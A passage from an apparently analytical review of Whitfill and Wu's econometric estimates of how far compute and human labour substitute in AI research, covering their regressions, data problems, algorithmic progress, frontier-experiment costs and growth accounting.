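where H is headcount, w is pay and r is the price of compute. If q is always 33, then ln q is just another constant and the estimate of σ is unaffected. If q varies, the estimate is still right on average as long as q is unrelated to w/r. Whitfill added that the discrepancy should nevertheless make people less certain of the results.

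The algebra is correct, but the defence requires q to be unrelated to the price ratio. That ratio has climbed for a decade, so the defence fails if the share of compute missing from the list also has a trend. By the same arithmetic as before, the measured σ would be too low by 0.40 if q rose from 10 to 33 while the price ratio rose 20-fold, and too high by 0.37 if q fell from 100 to 33 over the same period.

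The value of q could have risen or fallen. Companies have become more secretive, and Cunningham and colleagues note that data on the training compute of models released since 2024 are scarce, which suggests a rising q. But a laboratory in 2015 might have run hundreds of experiments and published few models large enough for anyone to list, which would make the early q high. The $1 billion figure covers one company in one year, so it can show that q was large but not whether it was rising or falling.

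The rule for years without a major release also makes q fluctuate. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. A company growing at that pace increases its research compute even in a year without a major release, but under the rule it is recorded as unchanged. These errors mostly average out if releases come at regular intervals, though 27 rows are too few for much averaging.

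Spending figures would be a better basis for future estimates. According to Epoch AI's documentation, OpenAI's cloud compute bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion. Public filings have begun to replace leaks as the source of Anthropic's figures. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Epoch AI puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

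Anthropic's compute bill grew nearly fourfold in a year, while its staff, by the rough count above, slightly more than doubled. Compute per employee there is still rising fast. But these totals include the cost of serving customers, so they cannot simply replace research compute in the panel. They also start too late to cover the years before 2023, when most of the change in relative prices took place.

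### Work that no employee does

Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems did none of the research before 2025, so they count only human staff as cognitive labour. They consider this assumption very defensible up to 2023 but borderline for 2024, and therefore exclude 2024 from one of their checks.

The assumption would not hold if the panel were extended to 2026. According to Mint, Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the company's core business plan is to automate its own research.

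Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month. This fits OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, which is between six and seven doublings.

None of these figures measures research labour. Engineers may accept longer code from a machine than they would have written themselves, and coding is only part of research. Cunningham and colleagues collect some more direct estimates. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic reported a gain of roughly 4 times for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Both estimates rely on people's own judgement.

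Let m be the factor by which AI help multiplies the research labour of each employee. If the help costs little, the company gets m times the labour for the same pay, so a unit of labour costs only w/m. Headcount then understates labour, and pay overstates its price. The relation becomes

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln m

A regression that leaves out m attributes part of the last term to prices. Suppose m rises from 1 to 4 while pay rises 20-fold relative to the price of compute. A true σ of 2.5 would then come out as 1.8, and a true σ of 0.5 as 0.7. In both cases, ignoring the growth in AI help moves the estimate closer to 1. If m instead rose to 45, the figure for code, a true σ of 2.5 would come out as 0.6, wrongly implying that compute and labour are complements. Any estimate that used 2026 headcount would therefore depend heavily on m, which nobody has measured well.

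AI help uses chips, some of which OpenAI already counts as research compute. Separating labour from compute in a newer panel would require data on how much the companies spend on inference for research, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no such data.

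## The estimate from compute and wage prices

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ by comparing changes in each company's compute per employee with changes in the price of labour relative to compute. They assume that a company moves its budget between chips and people until the last dollar spent on either adds the same amount of research.

### From cost minimisation to a straight line

The four companies were also deciding how large a model to train and how many customers to serve. To avoid modelling those choices, Whitfill and Wu split each company's problem in two. The company first decides how much training compute, inference compute and research effort it wants in a given year. It then looks for the cheapest mix of research compute and staff that delivers that effort. Estimating σ requires only the second step, in which the company minimises

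wH + rK_res, subject to F(K_res, H) = F̄

Here w and r are again pay and the price of compute, and F̄ is the research effort the company is aiming for. At the cheapest mix, the research gained from one more unit of compute, divided by the research gained from one more employee, equals r/w. With the CES function this becomes

[γ/(1 − γ)] × (K_res/H)^(−1/σ) = r/w

Solving for compute per employee and taking logarithms gives

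ln(K_res/H) = σ ln(w/r) + σ ln(γ/(1 − γ))

Because the last term is a constant, the data should lie along a straight line with slope σ on a graph of log compute per employee against log relative pay. The parameters θ, φ and λ drop out because they affect how much progress a given effort yields but not the cheapest way to produce that effort.

How a company responds to prices depends heavily on the slope, σ. If pay rises 20-fold relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises 4.5-fold at σ = 0.5, 20-fold at σ = 1 and more than 2,000-fold at σ = 2.58. Compute spending per dollar of pay falls by more than three quarters at σ = 0.5, stays the same at σ = 1 and rises about 114-fold at σ = 2.58. In Whitfill and Wu's data, compute's share of the research budget grew even as compute became far cheaper relative to pay, which points to a σ above 1.

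The regression also includes firm fixed effects, which give each company its own constant. If DeepMind always used three times as much compute per employee as OpenAI at the same prices, perhaps because Google owns it and makes its own chips, the constants would absorb the difference. The estimate then depends only on how each company changed over time. DeepSeek has two rows, so it contributes only the change between 2023 and 2024.

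Fixed effects do not control for differences that change over time. If research came to need more compute per person as the field developed, γ would rise, and so would the term that the regression treats as constant for each company. The regression does not include a separate constant for each year, which would remove a drift common to all four companies. Adding these constants would also remove most of the fall in compute prices, which the companies shared, and leave very little variation from which to estimate σ.

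### The main result and its two errors

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ = 2.58 from 27 observations and report two standard errors, 0.34 and 0.66. The first is clustered by firm, because successive years at one company are not independent evidence. If OpenAI used unusually large amounts of compute in 2020 for some reason other than prices, it probably did so in 2021 as well. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for applied economists, explains that clustering allows any pattern of dependence within a cluster but assumes independence between clusters.

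The four companies are unlikely to be independent of one another, because all of them responded to the same discoveries and most rented similar chips. Also, the formula for the clustered standard error is justified only when there are many clusters, and here there are four. The usual calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.3. A common precaution with few clusters is to use a t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one, in this case three, which widens the interval to between 1.5 and 3.7.

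The larger error, 0.66, also accounts for the guesswork in the data. Whitfill and Wu judged how uncertain they were about each variable, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation that repeatedly added random noise of that size and re-estimated σ. They combined it with a bootstrap, which redraws the four companies at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. About one draw in 16 contains neither DeepMind nor OpenAI and relies entirely on the few rows for Anthropic and DeepSeek. With this error, the usual interval is 1.3 to 3.9, still above 1.

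The simulated noise is independent across variables, so it cannot reproduce shared trends in their errors, which could bias the slope. Neither error estimate allows for the possibility that the equation is wrong. The regression accounts for 86 per cent of the variation in compute per employee, but a close fit is weak evidence when both series trend steeply upwards.

### Restricting the sample and changing the prices

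Whitfill and Wu re-estimated σ in several ways.

| Version | σ | Standard error | Monte Carlo error | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 27 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 16 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 23 |
| DeepMind alone | 2.30 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 11 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 27 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.31 | – | 27 |

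Leaving out 2024 hardly changes the estimate, which mildly supports the assumption that AI systems did no research before 2025. The DeepMind result is more useful, because nearly all of its pay data come from company accounts. Its standard error of 0.56 cannot be clustered by firm with only one firm, and the paper does not report how it was calculated. The interval for DeepMind, including the Monte Carlo error, runs from 0.7 to 3.9 and so includes 1.

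Starting the sample in 2020 lowers σ to 1.49. This is 0.7 standard errors above 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.8, so the data cannot distinguish strong complements from strong substitutes. The years since 2020 are also the most like the present. A fall in σ over time could explain the lower estimate, and would make it harder for labour to keep replacing compute. But the shorter sample also has a narrower range of prices, and 12 of its 16 rows use pay that Whitfill and Wu inferred from job advertisements and similar sources. Noise in relative pay tends to flatten the fitted line, which lowers the estimate of σ. The drop from 2.58 is also within the margin of error.

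The paper calls the results qualitatively similar in every case, meaning that compute and labour are always substitutes in this version of the model. That is wrong for the estimate with different compute prices, where σ is 0.89 and they are barely complements. This estimate is about one standard error below 1, so it does not exclude Cobb-Douglas or a σ slightly above 1. But it is more than four Monte Carlo standard errors below the low end of the cautious interval around the main estimate, which is about 1.5. Changing the price series moved σ far more than either of the published standard errors would imply.

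The paper says only that the change adjusts how compute prices are calculated. A comment by Whitfill in the forum discussion almost certainly explains the change.

### Correcting for better algorithms

The main estimate uses the price of a raw operation on a chip, but algorithms improved over the same decade, so a given number of operations could do more useful research. Davidson's objection that better algorithms make experiments cheaper, as well as AI labour, therefore applies here too. Whitfill accepts in a comment that, if Davidson is right, the original regression understated how fast compute was getting cheaper.

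Let one unit of research compute now do the work of A units in the base year. Research effort becomes F(A × K_res, H), and a unit of effective compute costs r/A. Substituting both into the original equation gives

ln(A × K_res/H) = σ ln(wA/r) + constant

Moving ln A from the left side to the right gives

ln(K_res/H) = σ ln(w/r) + (σ − 1) ln A + constant

Better algorithms have two opposite effects on the number of chips a company wants per employee. They make effective compute cheaper, so the company wants more of it, and σ measures how much more. They also let each chip do more, so the company needs fewer chips for the same effective compute. The two effects cancel when σ = 1.

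Nobody observes A directly, so Whitfill assumed that it doubles every eight months, following an estimate from Epoch AI, and re-estimated σ with firm fixed effects. This gave 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. The paper's figures for different compute prices are 0.893 and 0.103, so the two calculations are very probably the same.

The revised estimate appears to contain a mistake. In Whitfill's comment, the equation for the new regression is

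ln(K_res/H) = σ ln(wA/r) + constant

This equation adjusts the price of compute, but not its quantity, for better algorithms, so the coefficient on ln A is σ when it should be σ − 1. The paper's brief description mentions only prices, which is consistent with this reading.

The main estimate of 2.58 does not adjust for better algorithms. This adjustment would not change what a company spends on compute, because A × K_res units at a price of r/A cost the same as K_res units at r. In this model, spending on compute rises relative to spending on staff as effective compute gets cheaper only if σ is above 1. The estimate of 2.58 implies that relative spending on compute did rise in these data. With the adjustment, the same rise in spending accompanied a larger fall in price, which brings σ closer to 1 but cannot take it below 1.

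The published estimates allow a rough calculation of the correct elasticity. Slopes of 2.58 and 0.89 are consistent if relative pay rose about 1.7-fold a year and compute per employee about 4.1-fold. If A doubles every eight months, it grows 2.8-fold a year. Effective compute per employee then rose about 11.7-fold a year, while pay relative to the price of effective compute rose 4.9-fold. The elasticity is ln 11.7 / ln 4.9, or about 1.5.

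This calculation treats every series as a smooth trend, so it can't replace rerunning the regression, which anyone could do with the data Whitfill has posted. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | σ if only the price is adjusted | σ if price and quantity are adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.12 times | 2.1 | 2.3 |
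| 1.5 times | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 times | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 3.5 times | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The higher rates come from studies that Cunningham and colleagues list. Two of these cover all the algorithms used to build a model, not just those for pretraining, and put annual progress at factors of 3.5 and 10. Gundlach and colleagues found the rate of 1.5 for pretraining at small scale, which may be more relevant to experiments.

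The lowest rate follows from Whitfill's own criticism of the Epoch AI estimate, which compares language models of different dates and sizes and assumes that the quality of algorithms depends only on the year. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Whitfill objects that some companies have better algorithms than others, and that a company decides how much data and compute to use after seeing how good its algorithms are. A company whose algorithms put it ahead may see little need to train on more data. Its models would then perform well with modest amounts of data, and an analyst who could not see the better algorithms would underestimate how much data matters.

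Some evidence supports this. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed give an exponent of about 0.37 for the effect of more data, while the Epoch AI estimate implies about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is divided by this exponent, so it could be about nine times too high. Efficiency would then double every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and the Epoch AI researchers attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data. In simulations with a true rate of 45 per cent a year, moderate selection of this kind gave an estimate of 93 per cent, and selection in the opposite direction gave 16.5 per cent.

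With both adjustments, σ stays between 1.3 and 2.6 across the whole range of rates. The exact value is uncertain, but on this evidence compute and labour remain substitutes in the raw-compute version. The 0.89 estimate should carry little weight. Even if σ were below 1, φ would still not need to exceed 1, because that requirement disappears when better algorithms increase effective research compute as much as effective AI labour.

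### Did prices cause the change?

Whitfill's argument about selection also applies to the estimate of σ. The regression treats relative prices as the cause of changes in compute per employee, but a third factor could move both, a problem economists call endogeneity. Whitfill and Wu give the example of a general advance in the productivity of AI research. Researchers become better at using large amounts of compute, so companies give each of them more. Researchers also become more valuable and scarce, so their pay rises. Compute per employee and relative pay then rise together even if companies have not replaced any researchers with compute.

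An advance that made compute and labour equally more productive would not affect the cheapest mix of the two, but advances that favour compute could raise the measured σ. If the true σ were 0.5, a 20-fold rise in relative pay would increase compute per employee only 4.5-fold. Other causes, such as these advances, would have to increase it a further 500-fold over the same period to produce a measured σ of 2.58. If the true σ were 1, they would have to increase it a further 114-fold.

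The period was unusual, which may explain why these factors are so large. Companies learned that language models kept improving as they grew, which gave them a reason to use more compute whatever its price. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that the training compute of leading models has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, a pace that gives a 500-fold increase in about four years. Because research compute in the data is a fixed third of training compute, every increase in model size counts as an increase in research compute, whatever the reason for it.

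To deal with endogeneity, Whitfill and Wu use an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts relative prices but has no other connection with compute per employee. They first predict relative prices from the instrument, then estimate σ using only the predicted variation. Their instrument is the local wage for skilled workers, converted at current exchange rates. A company in an expensive city has to pay its researchers more, whether or not AI research has become more productive. With this instrument, they estimate σ to be 2.77.

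A usable instrument has to predict prices well, and this one seems to. The first-stage F-statistic, which measures the strength of the prediction, is 125, far above the rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. But much of the change in relative prices came from the falling price of compute, which local wages cannot have caused, so part of the strong prediction must simply reflect two series that moved in the same direction over the decade.

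The instrument must also satisfy the exclusion restriction, which means that local wages must affect compute per employee only through relative prices. Whitfill and Wu argue that local wage trends are unlikely to change a global AI company's technology quickly. Even if they are right, local wages rose during the same years in which models grew and research came to use more compute. Without a constant for each year, the instrument picks up that common trend, so the original problem remains. Causation may also run the other way in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, since an AI boom raises the pay of skilled workers across the city.

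Some of the variation in the instrument is more convincing because it is unconnected with AI. For example, the pound fell sharply after Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, which made DeepMind's London staff cheaper in dollars. An estimate based only on such variation would be much more credible, but with a few companies in a few cities it would probably be too imprecise to be useful. The published estimate combines this variation with the general rise in wages.

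The instrument helps correct for random errors in the pay data, which would otherwise bias the estimate of σ towards zero. The small increase from 2.58 to 2.77 is consistent with such a correction, but it is well within the margin of error. Whitfill and Wu wrote that they were still thinking about better instruments. Whitfill also accepted in the forum discussion that rapid hiring has costs beyond pay, which the data leave out. Adding the previous year's headcount to the regression might partly correct for these costs.

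## The estimate that counts frontier-scale experiments

The raw-compute version of Whitfill and Wu's model, which gave a σ of 2.58, treats a given amount of research compute as equally useful whether a company's largest model is small or enormous. Their alternative version replaces research compute with the number of frontier experiments a company can run:

E = x × K_res / K_tra

As before, x is the fixed benefit of extrapolating from smaller runs. With this input, σ comes out close to zero.

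The answers differ because the two versions use different prices for the same spending. In the raw version, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute as it got cheaper relative to pay, so the estimate of σ was high. But training runs grew faster than the price of an operation fell, so a frontier experiment became more expensive relative to pay. In the alternative version, companies therefore spent a growing share on an input that was getting more expensive, presumably because they could not do without it.

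### Adding training compute to the regression

A frontier experiment costs r × K_tra / x, where r is the price of a unit of compute. If that price halves and the company's largest model needs ten times as much compute as before, a full-size experiment costs five times as much.

The company again looks for the cheapest way to reach a given research effort, now F(E, H). The condition for the cheapest mix has the same form as in the raw version, with experiments in place of compute and their cost in place of r:

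ln(E/H) = σ ln(wx / (r × K_tra)) + σ ln(γ/(1 − γ))

Writing out E and collecting terms gives

ln(K_res/H) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln K_tra + constant

The constant absorbs x and γ. The only difference from the raw regression is the training-compute term, whose coefficient the model predicts to be 1 − σ. At σ = 1, this term vanishes and the two regressions are the same. At σ = 0, compute per employee rises in proportion to training compute and does not respond to prices.

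Whitfill and Wu estimated both coefficients from the data, without imposing the predicted one, and took the coefficient on relative pay as their estimate of σ.

### A result below zero

| Version | σ | Standard error | Monte Carlo error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 2020 onwards | −0.77 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Without 2024 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| DeepMind alone | −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
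| Compute prices calculated differently | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 0.13 | 0.38 | – |

The 95 per cent confidence interval around the main estimate runs from −0.4 to 0.2 with the clustered error, and from −0.9 to 0.7 with the Monte Carlo error. Both intervals lie below 1, so on these figures experiments and labour are complements. The checks mostly support this conclusion. The estimate for DeepMind, which has the best pay data, is almost exactly zero.

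The check with different compute prices adds little. Algorithmic progress cancels out of the ratio K_res/K_tra, so the relevant estimate for the frontier version is the one that doesn't adjust for it.

A negative σ is impossible in the model. It would mean that a cost-minimising company uses more experiments per researcher when experiments become more expensive relative to researchers. But if the new mix were cheapest at the new prices, it would also have been cheaper than the old mix at the old prices, so the company would already have been using it. In the CES formula, a σ of −0.10 implies a ρ of about 11, and for any ρ above 1 the mix that satisfies the equation is the most expensive way to reach a given output.

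Whitfill and Wu read the result as zero plus statistical error. At σ = 0 the inputs are perfect complements, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The main estimate is easily close enough to zero for that reading. The estimate from 2020 onwards is harder to attribute to error, because it is 1.7 standard errors below zero, the lowest value possible in the model.

### Only headcount moves

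Research compute in the data is always one third of training compute, so E is always x/3. A company in the data can run the same number of frontier experiments in 2014 as in 2024.

With K_res fixed at K_tra/3, training compute appears on both sides of the equation, and what remains is

H ∝ (r × K_tra / w)^σ

The model now predicts only headcount, which depends on the cost of a frontier experiment relative to employees' pay. When that relative cost rises, the company hires many more people to compensate if σ is high, but headcount does not change if σ is zero.

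The R² of 0.98, against 0.86 in the raw version, is therefore weak evidence for the model. Training compute grew by many orders of magnitude, and the regression uses it to explain a quantity that consists mostly of training compute. Suppose headcount were pure noise, typically differing from its average by a factor of 1.65, while training compute typically differed from its own average by a factor of 55. The regression would still have an R² of about 0.98.

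The reduced equation also implies that the coefficient on training compute should equal 1 − σ. The paper does not report a test of this, but a rough one is possible. If σ is −0.10, the coefficient should be 1.10, and headcount should have shrunk as experiments became more expensive. Instead, according to Heninger's figures, headcount grew by a factor of 1.4 a year at DeepMind and 2 a year at OpenAI. The regression can only fit this growth by giving training compute a coefficient below 1.

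The size of the discrepancy follows from the growth rates that fit the two raw-compute estimates, with relative pay rising about 1.7-fold a year and compute per employee 4.1-fold. If headcount grew 1.5-fold a year, training compute grew about 6.2-fold, and its coefficient would have to be about 0.8 instead of 1.10. The cost of a frontier experiment relative to pay would have risen about 3.6-fold a year, so imposing the model's restriction gives a σ of ln 1.5 / ln 3.6, or about 0.3. Headcount growth of 1.4-fold gives much the same σ, and 2-fold growth gives 0.4.

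Unlike −0.10, a σ of 0.3 is possible in the model, and it is only one Monte Carlo error away from the published estimate. At that value, experiments and labour are still strong complements. A regression with the restriction imposed would be a better test than this rough calculation.

Errors in the pay data are a further reason to distrust an estimate near zero. Relative pay and training compute both rose steeply, so little variation in relative pay is left once the regression controls for training compute. Suppose errors make up 5 per cent of the variation in measured relative pay, and training compute explains 90 per cent. Half of the remaining variation is then error, so the estimated σ is half its true value. In the raw version, the same errors would lower σ by only 5 per cent. Errors in headcount still bias σ towards 1.

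The local-wage instrument, which should correct for random errors in pay, raises the estimate from −0.10 to 0.13. But the first-stage F-statistic drops from 125 in the raw version to 9.9, just under the usual minimum of 10. Most of the instrument's apparent strength evidently came from the upward trend it shared with training compute. The standard error of 0.38 is unreliable too, because the instrument is so weak.

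### How many frontier experiments can a company run?

In a footnote, Whitfill and Wu warn that a changing ratio of research compute to training compute could make both estimates wrong, and the frontier one "badly wrong". The one-third ratio came from the press figures for OpenAI in 2024, which were $1 billion for research compute and $3 billion for training compute.

Epoch AI later reanalysed those figures, assuming that the $1 billion was half of a cost spread over two years. On that assumption, OpenAI would have incurred about $2 billion of research compute costs in 2024, and the ratio would be two thirds even using the company's own labels. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates "training" from "research", so Epoch AI added the two together, which gives about $5 billion, and estimated the cost of the final training runs independently. The spending figures came from documents for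 investors and included projections for the last quarter of the year.

The relevant ratio for the frontier version is between spending on experiments and spending on final runs. Denain and Wu's estimated shares imply that OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other development compute for every dollar spent on final runs, which is about 28 times the ratio in the data. The corresponding figures were $7.10 for Z.ai and $3.40 for MiniMax. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models.

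These ratios somewhat overstate the number of experiments. Part of the money paid for synthetic data, and Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If each dollar buys half as many operations in experiments as in final runs, OpenAI could run fewer than five full-size experiments for each unit of final training compute, rather than nine.

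A fixed ratio of nine would not distort the estimate, because the constant would absorb it, but a changing ratio would. There is some evidence that the ratio changes quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's development compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's. If final runs had cost $500 million in total each year, the ratio would have risen from 9 to 17.

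The ratio may also depend on whether a company leads or trails its competitors. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what has worked for the leaders. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai does not, so the evidence is weak. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic both started behind and later led, and a constant for each company cannot capture such a change.

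The years before 2024 matter most, and nobody has published figures for them. Models in 2014 were tiny by later standards, and a company could probably have repeated its largest run many times. If so, the number of frontier experiments fell over the decade as their cost rose, and companies replaced experiments with people more than the data show. The table uses the same smooth trends as before, with nine frontier experiments in 2024 and a range of values for 2014. The last column gives the ceiling on research effort when labour grows without limit, with equal weights and a starting effort of 1.

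| Frontier experiments a company could run in 2014 | Implied σ | Ceiling on research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 9 (no change) | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | about 500 |
| 100,000 | just above 1 | none |

The number of experiments would have to fall implausibly far for experiments and labour to become substitutes. But a fall from several hundred to nine is easy to believe, and it would make them moderate complements instead of near-perfect ones. Unlimited labour could then raise research effort several times over, rather than by a tenth or a third.

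Progress in extrapolation would change σ in the opposite direction. Scaling laws came into use during this period and probably raised x, because they let researchers predict a large model's performance from smaller ones. If the ratio of research to training compute were constant and x had grown 1.5-fold a year, as fast as headcount, the number of informative experiments per researcher would have stayed the same even as experiments became more expensive. That would imply a σ of zero.

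### Gains that appear only at scale

The frontier-scale estimate is only as reliable as its premise that experiments must grow with the largest models. The best support for that premise comes from studies of algorithms whose benefits depend on scale.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced. They trained both at a range of small sizes, up to about 29 million parameters for the Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating from these results, they estimated that the Transformer would be about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2017 models. At the scale of 2023 models,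 even an early version of the Transformer would be 352 times as efficient.

They found one other large gain that grows with scale, which came from correcting the rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data. This correction and the switch to the Transformer made up 88 per cent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. All the innovations that help equally at every size together improved efficiency by a factor of only 2.6.

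Gundlach and colleagues conclude that important advances can look modest in small experiments, and that some might even look harmful. A shortage of compute would then prevent researchers from finding such advances, as well as from using them. Small experiments can also make ideas look better than they are. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

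However, an advance that helps mainly at large scale may still be visible at small scale. The study of the Transformer found the difference in slope with models thousands of times smaller than those at the frontier, and Gundlach and colleagues remark that many of these innovations were first explored at scales only slightly larger than theirs. Gundlach and colleagues did know which design to test, which is a considerable advantage. The projected gains also rest on extrapolation across several orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI objects that the dependence on scale might change with scale.

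The corrected rule for dividing compute is a better example of small experiments misleading researchers. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI derived the original rule in 2020 from models too small to reveal its error. Over the range they tested, it performs about as well as the later "Chinchilla" rule, but it does worse at larger sizes. Later researchers also blamed the error on not counting some of the parameters and on a badly chosen learning-rate schedule, and more careful work could have fixed both without a larger computer.

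Henry Josephson, writing for Epoch AI about the XLab review, takes a position between the two versions of the model. His team sorted past advances by whether they needed scale. Three advances that did not, including a way of normalising signals inside the network, together made a 165-million-parameter model 3.5 times as efficient. The Transformer's efficiency gain at large scale was 10 to 50 times. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, seemed of little use in 2019 because small models were not short of memory, but it became important once models grew. However, Josephson's team did not test each advance at several scales and classified them partly from the literature.

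Davidson objected that progress did not slow as frontier-size runs became rarer, and that researchers can extrapolate from smaller ones. Josephson thought this was fair, but replied that a "small" experiment at the leading companies now means one using dozens or hundreds of H100s. Experiments of this size probably give enough evidence to identify promising ideas without constant frontier runs.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests one way larger experiments can save labour. At a large enough scale, even a poorly built Transformer would clearly beat a well-tuned LSTM, so a researcher would need less skill to notice the improvement. Making the same discovery at small scale takes better judgement and more careful tuning. On this account, compute and skill can substitute for each other in finding an advance, at least up to a point, whereas a σ of zero would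 rule out any substitution.

A second difficulty is that some algorithmic gains depend on the scale of training runs. Forethought estimates that algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, compared with every seven months as companies actually scaled up. Even the slower rate may overstate small-scale progress, because most of that progress came from the Transformer. Research with a fixed stock of chips could therefore yield less than history suggests, even with plenty of experiments. Epoch AI calls this a compute bottleneck that models of an intelligence explosion have left out, though it adds that better data may explain much of the measured progress. Forethought thinks the implication could go either way, because a future stock of chips far larger than today's might let researchers find algorithms that nobody can find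 yet.

### Between fixed and proportional

The frontier version assumes that the necessary size of an experiment grows in proportion to the largest model. Experiments do not have to be close to full size, because a fixed x leaves σ unchanged. If the necessary size does not grow at all, the raw version is correct.

The truth is probably between these two cases, but with the growth rates used above, σ does not fall between the two estimates. Suppose the necessary size of an experiment grows with the square root of training compute, so that a model trained with 100 times the compute needs experiments 10 times as large. Each year, experiments would then have become about 45 per cent more expensive relative to pay, and companies would have run about 65 per cent more of them per researcher. No cost-minimising company with a fixed production function would do that, and the formula gives a σ of about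 −1.3.

The same contradiction arises whenever experiment size grows with training compute raised to a power between about 0.3 and 0.8. In those cases, either something besides prices increased the demand for compute or the one-third assumption is wrong. Either way, averaging 2.58 and −0.10 would be a mistake.

### Which version to believe

In their Effective Altruism Forum post, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the frontier-experiments version if they had to pick one. They reasoned that if the raw version were correctly specified, adding training compute as a control should not change the coefficient on relative pay, but it fell from 2.58 to −0.10. They conceded that this reasoning was far from airtight, because an extra control can worsen the bias when both versions are wrong. They concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck to an intelligence explosion, but did not change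 their views by a huge amount.

The paper gives the same argument but states no preference. It notes that the raw version has relatively better data and says it is not obvious which specification is correct.

The more neutral view is better, because the test cannot show what the forum version used it to show. Training compute in these data is research compute multiplied by three. Suppose the raw version is exactly right, with σ at 2.58, and some companies use more compute than prices alone would justify. The data then also show more training compute for those companies, and the regression attributes much of the effect of prices to training compute. If headcount rises 0.75 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in relative pay, and the unexplained variation in compute has four times the variance of the unexplained variation in headcount, adding the control gives training compute a coefficient of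 0.8 and lowers the coefficient on relative pay to −0.08. Strong substitution between compute and labour could therefore produce almost exactly the published result.

The reverse is equally possible. If experiments must grow with the largest models, the raw regression leaves out a variable that rose alongside relative pay, and its high σ reflects the growth of models more than any willingness to replace labour with compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this the main open question apart from data quality, and ask AI companies to publish how much compute they use for experiments, by research area and over time. Figures on the size of each experiment relative to the final model would help more, because readers could see whether experiments have grown in proportion.

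## Cost shares and growth accounting from headcount

Staff numbers can also be used in a simpler way than in the regressions, which track how each company responded to changing prices over a decade. The way a company divides its research budget in a single year indicates how much one more researcher or one more chip adds. Combined with growth rates for staff, compute and algorithmic efficiency, the budget shares give an estimate of the returns to research, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

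### How a budget share becomes an elasticity

The starting assumption, as in the regressions, is that companies minimise costs. If μ (mu) is the cost of one more unit of effort, then

r = μ × ∂F/∂K_res and w = μ × ∂F/∂L

where ∂F/∂K_res is the extra effort from one more unit of research compute, and ∂F/∂L the extra effort from one more unit of labour. Multiplying each equation by the quantity of the input turns prices into spending, so compute's share of the research budget is

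S_K = (∂F/∂K_res × K_res) / (∂F/∂K_res × K_res + ∂F/∂L × L)

With constant returns to scale, the denominator equals F, so compute's share equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute, which is the percentage rise in effort from one per cent more compute. If compute is two thirds of the budget, one per cent more compute raises effort by 0.67 per cent, and one per cent more labour raises it by 0.33 per cent. This holds for any smooth production function, whatever the value of σ. Cunningham and colleagues point out that assuming constant returns is harmless, because research effort is only an index and λ can account for any other returns to scale.

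Research effort therefore grows at the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by their budget shares:

g_F = S_K × g_K + S_L × g_L

The law of motion links this to algorithmic efficiency. Dividing it by A gives a growth rate of g_A = θA^(φ − 1)F^λ. If that rate is steady, growth in research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λg_F = (1 − φ)g_A. Rearranged, the returns to research are

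λ/(1 − φ) = g_A / g_F

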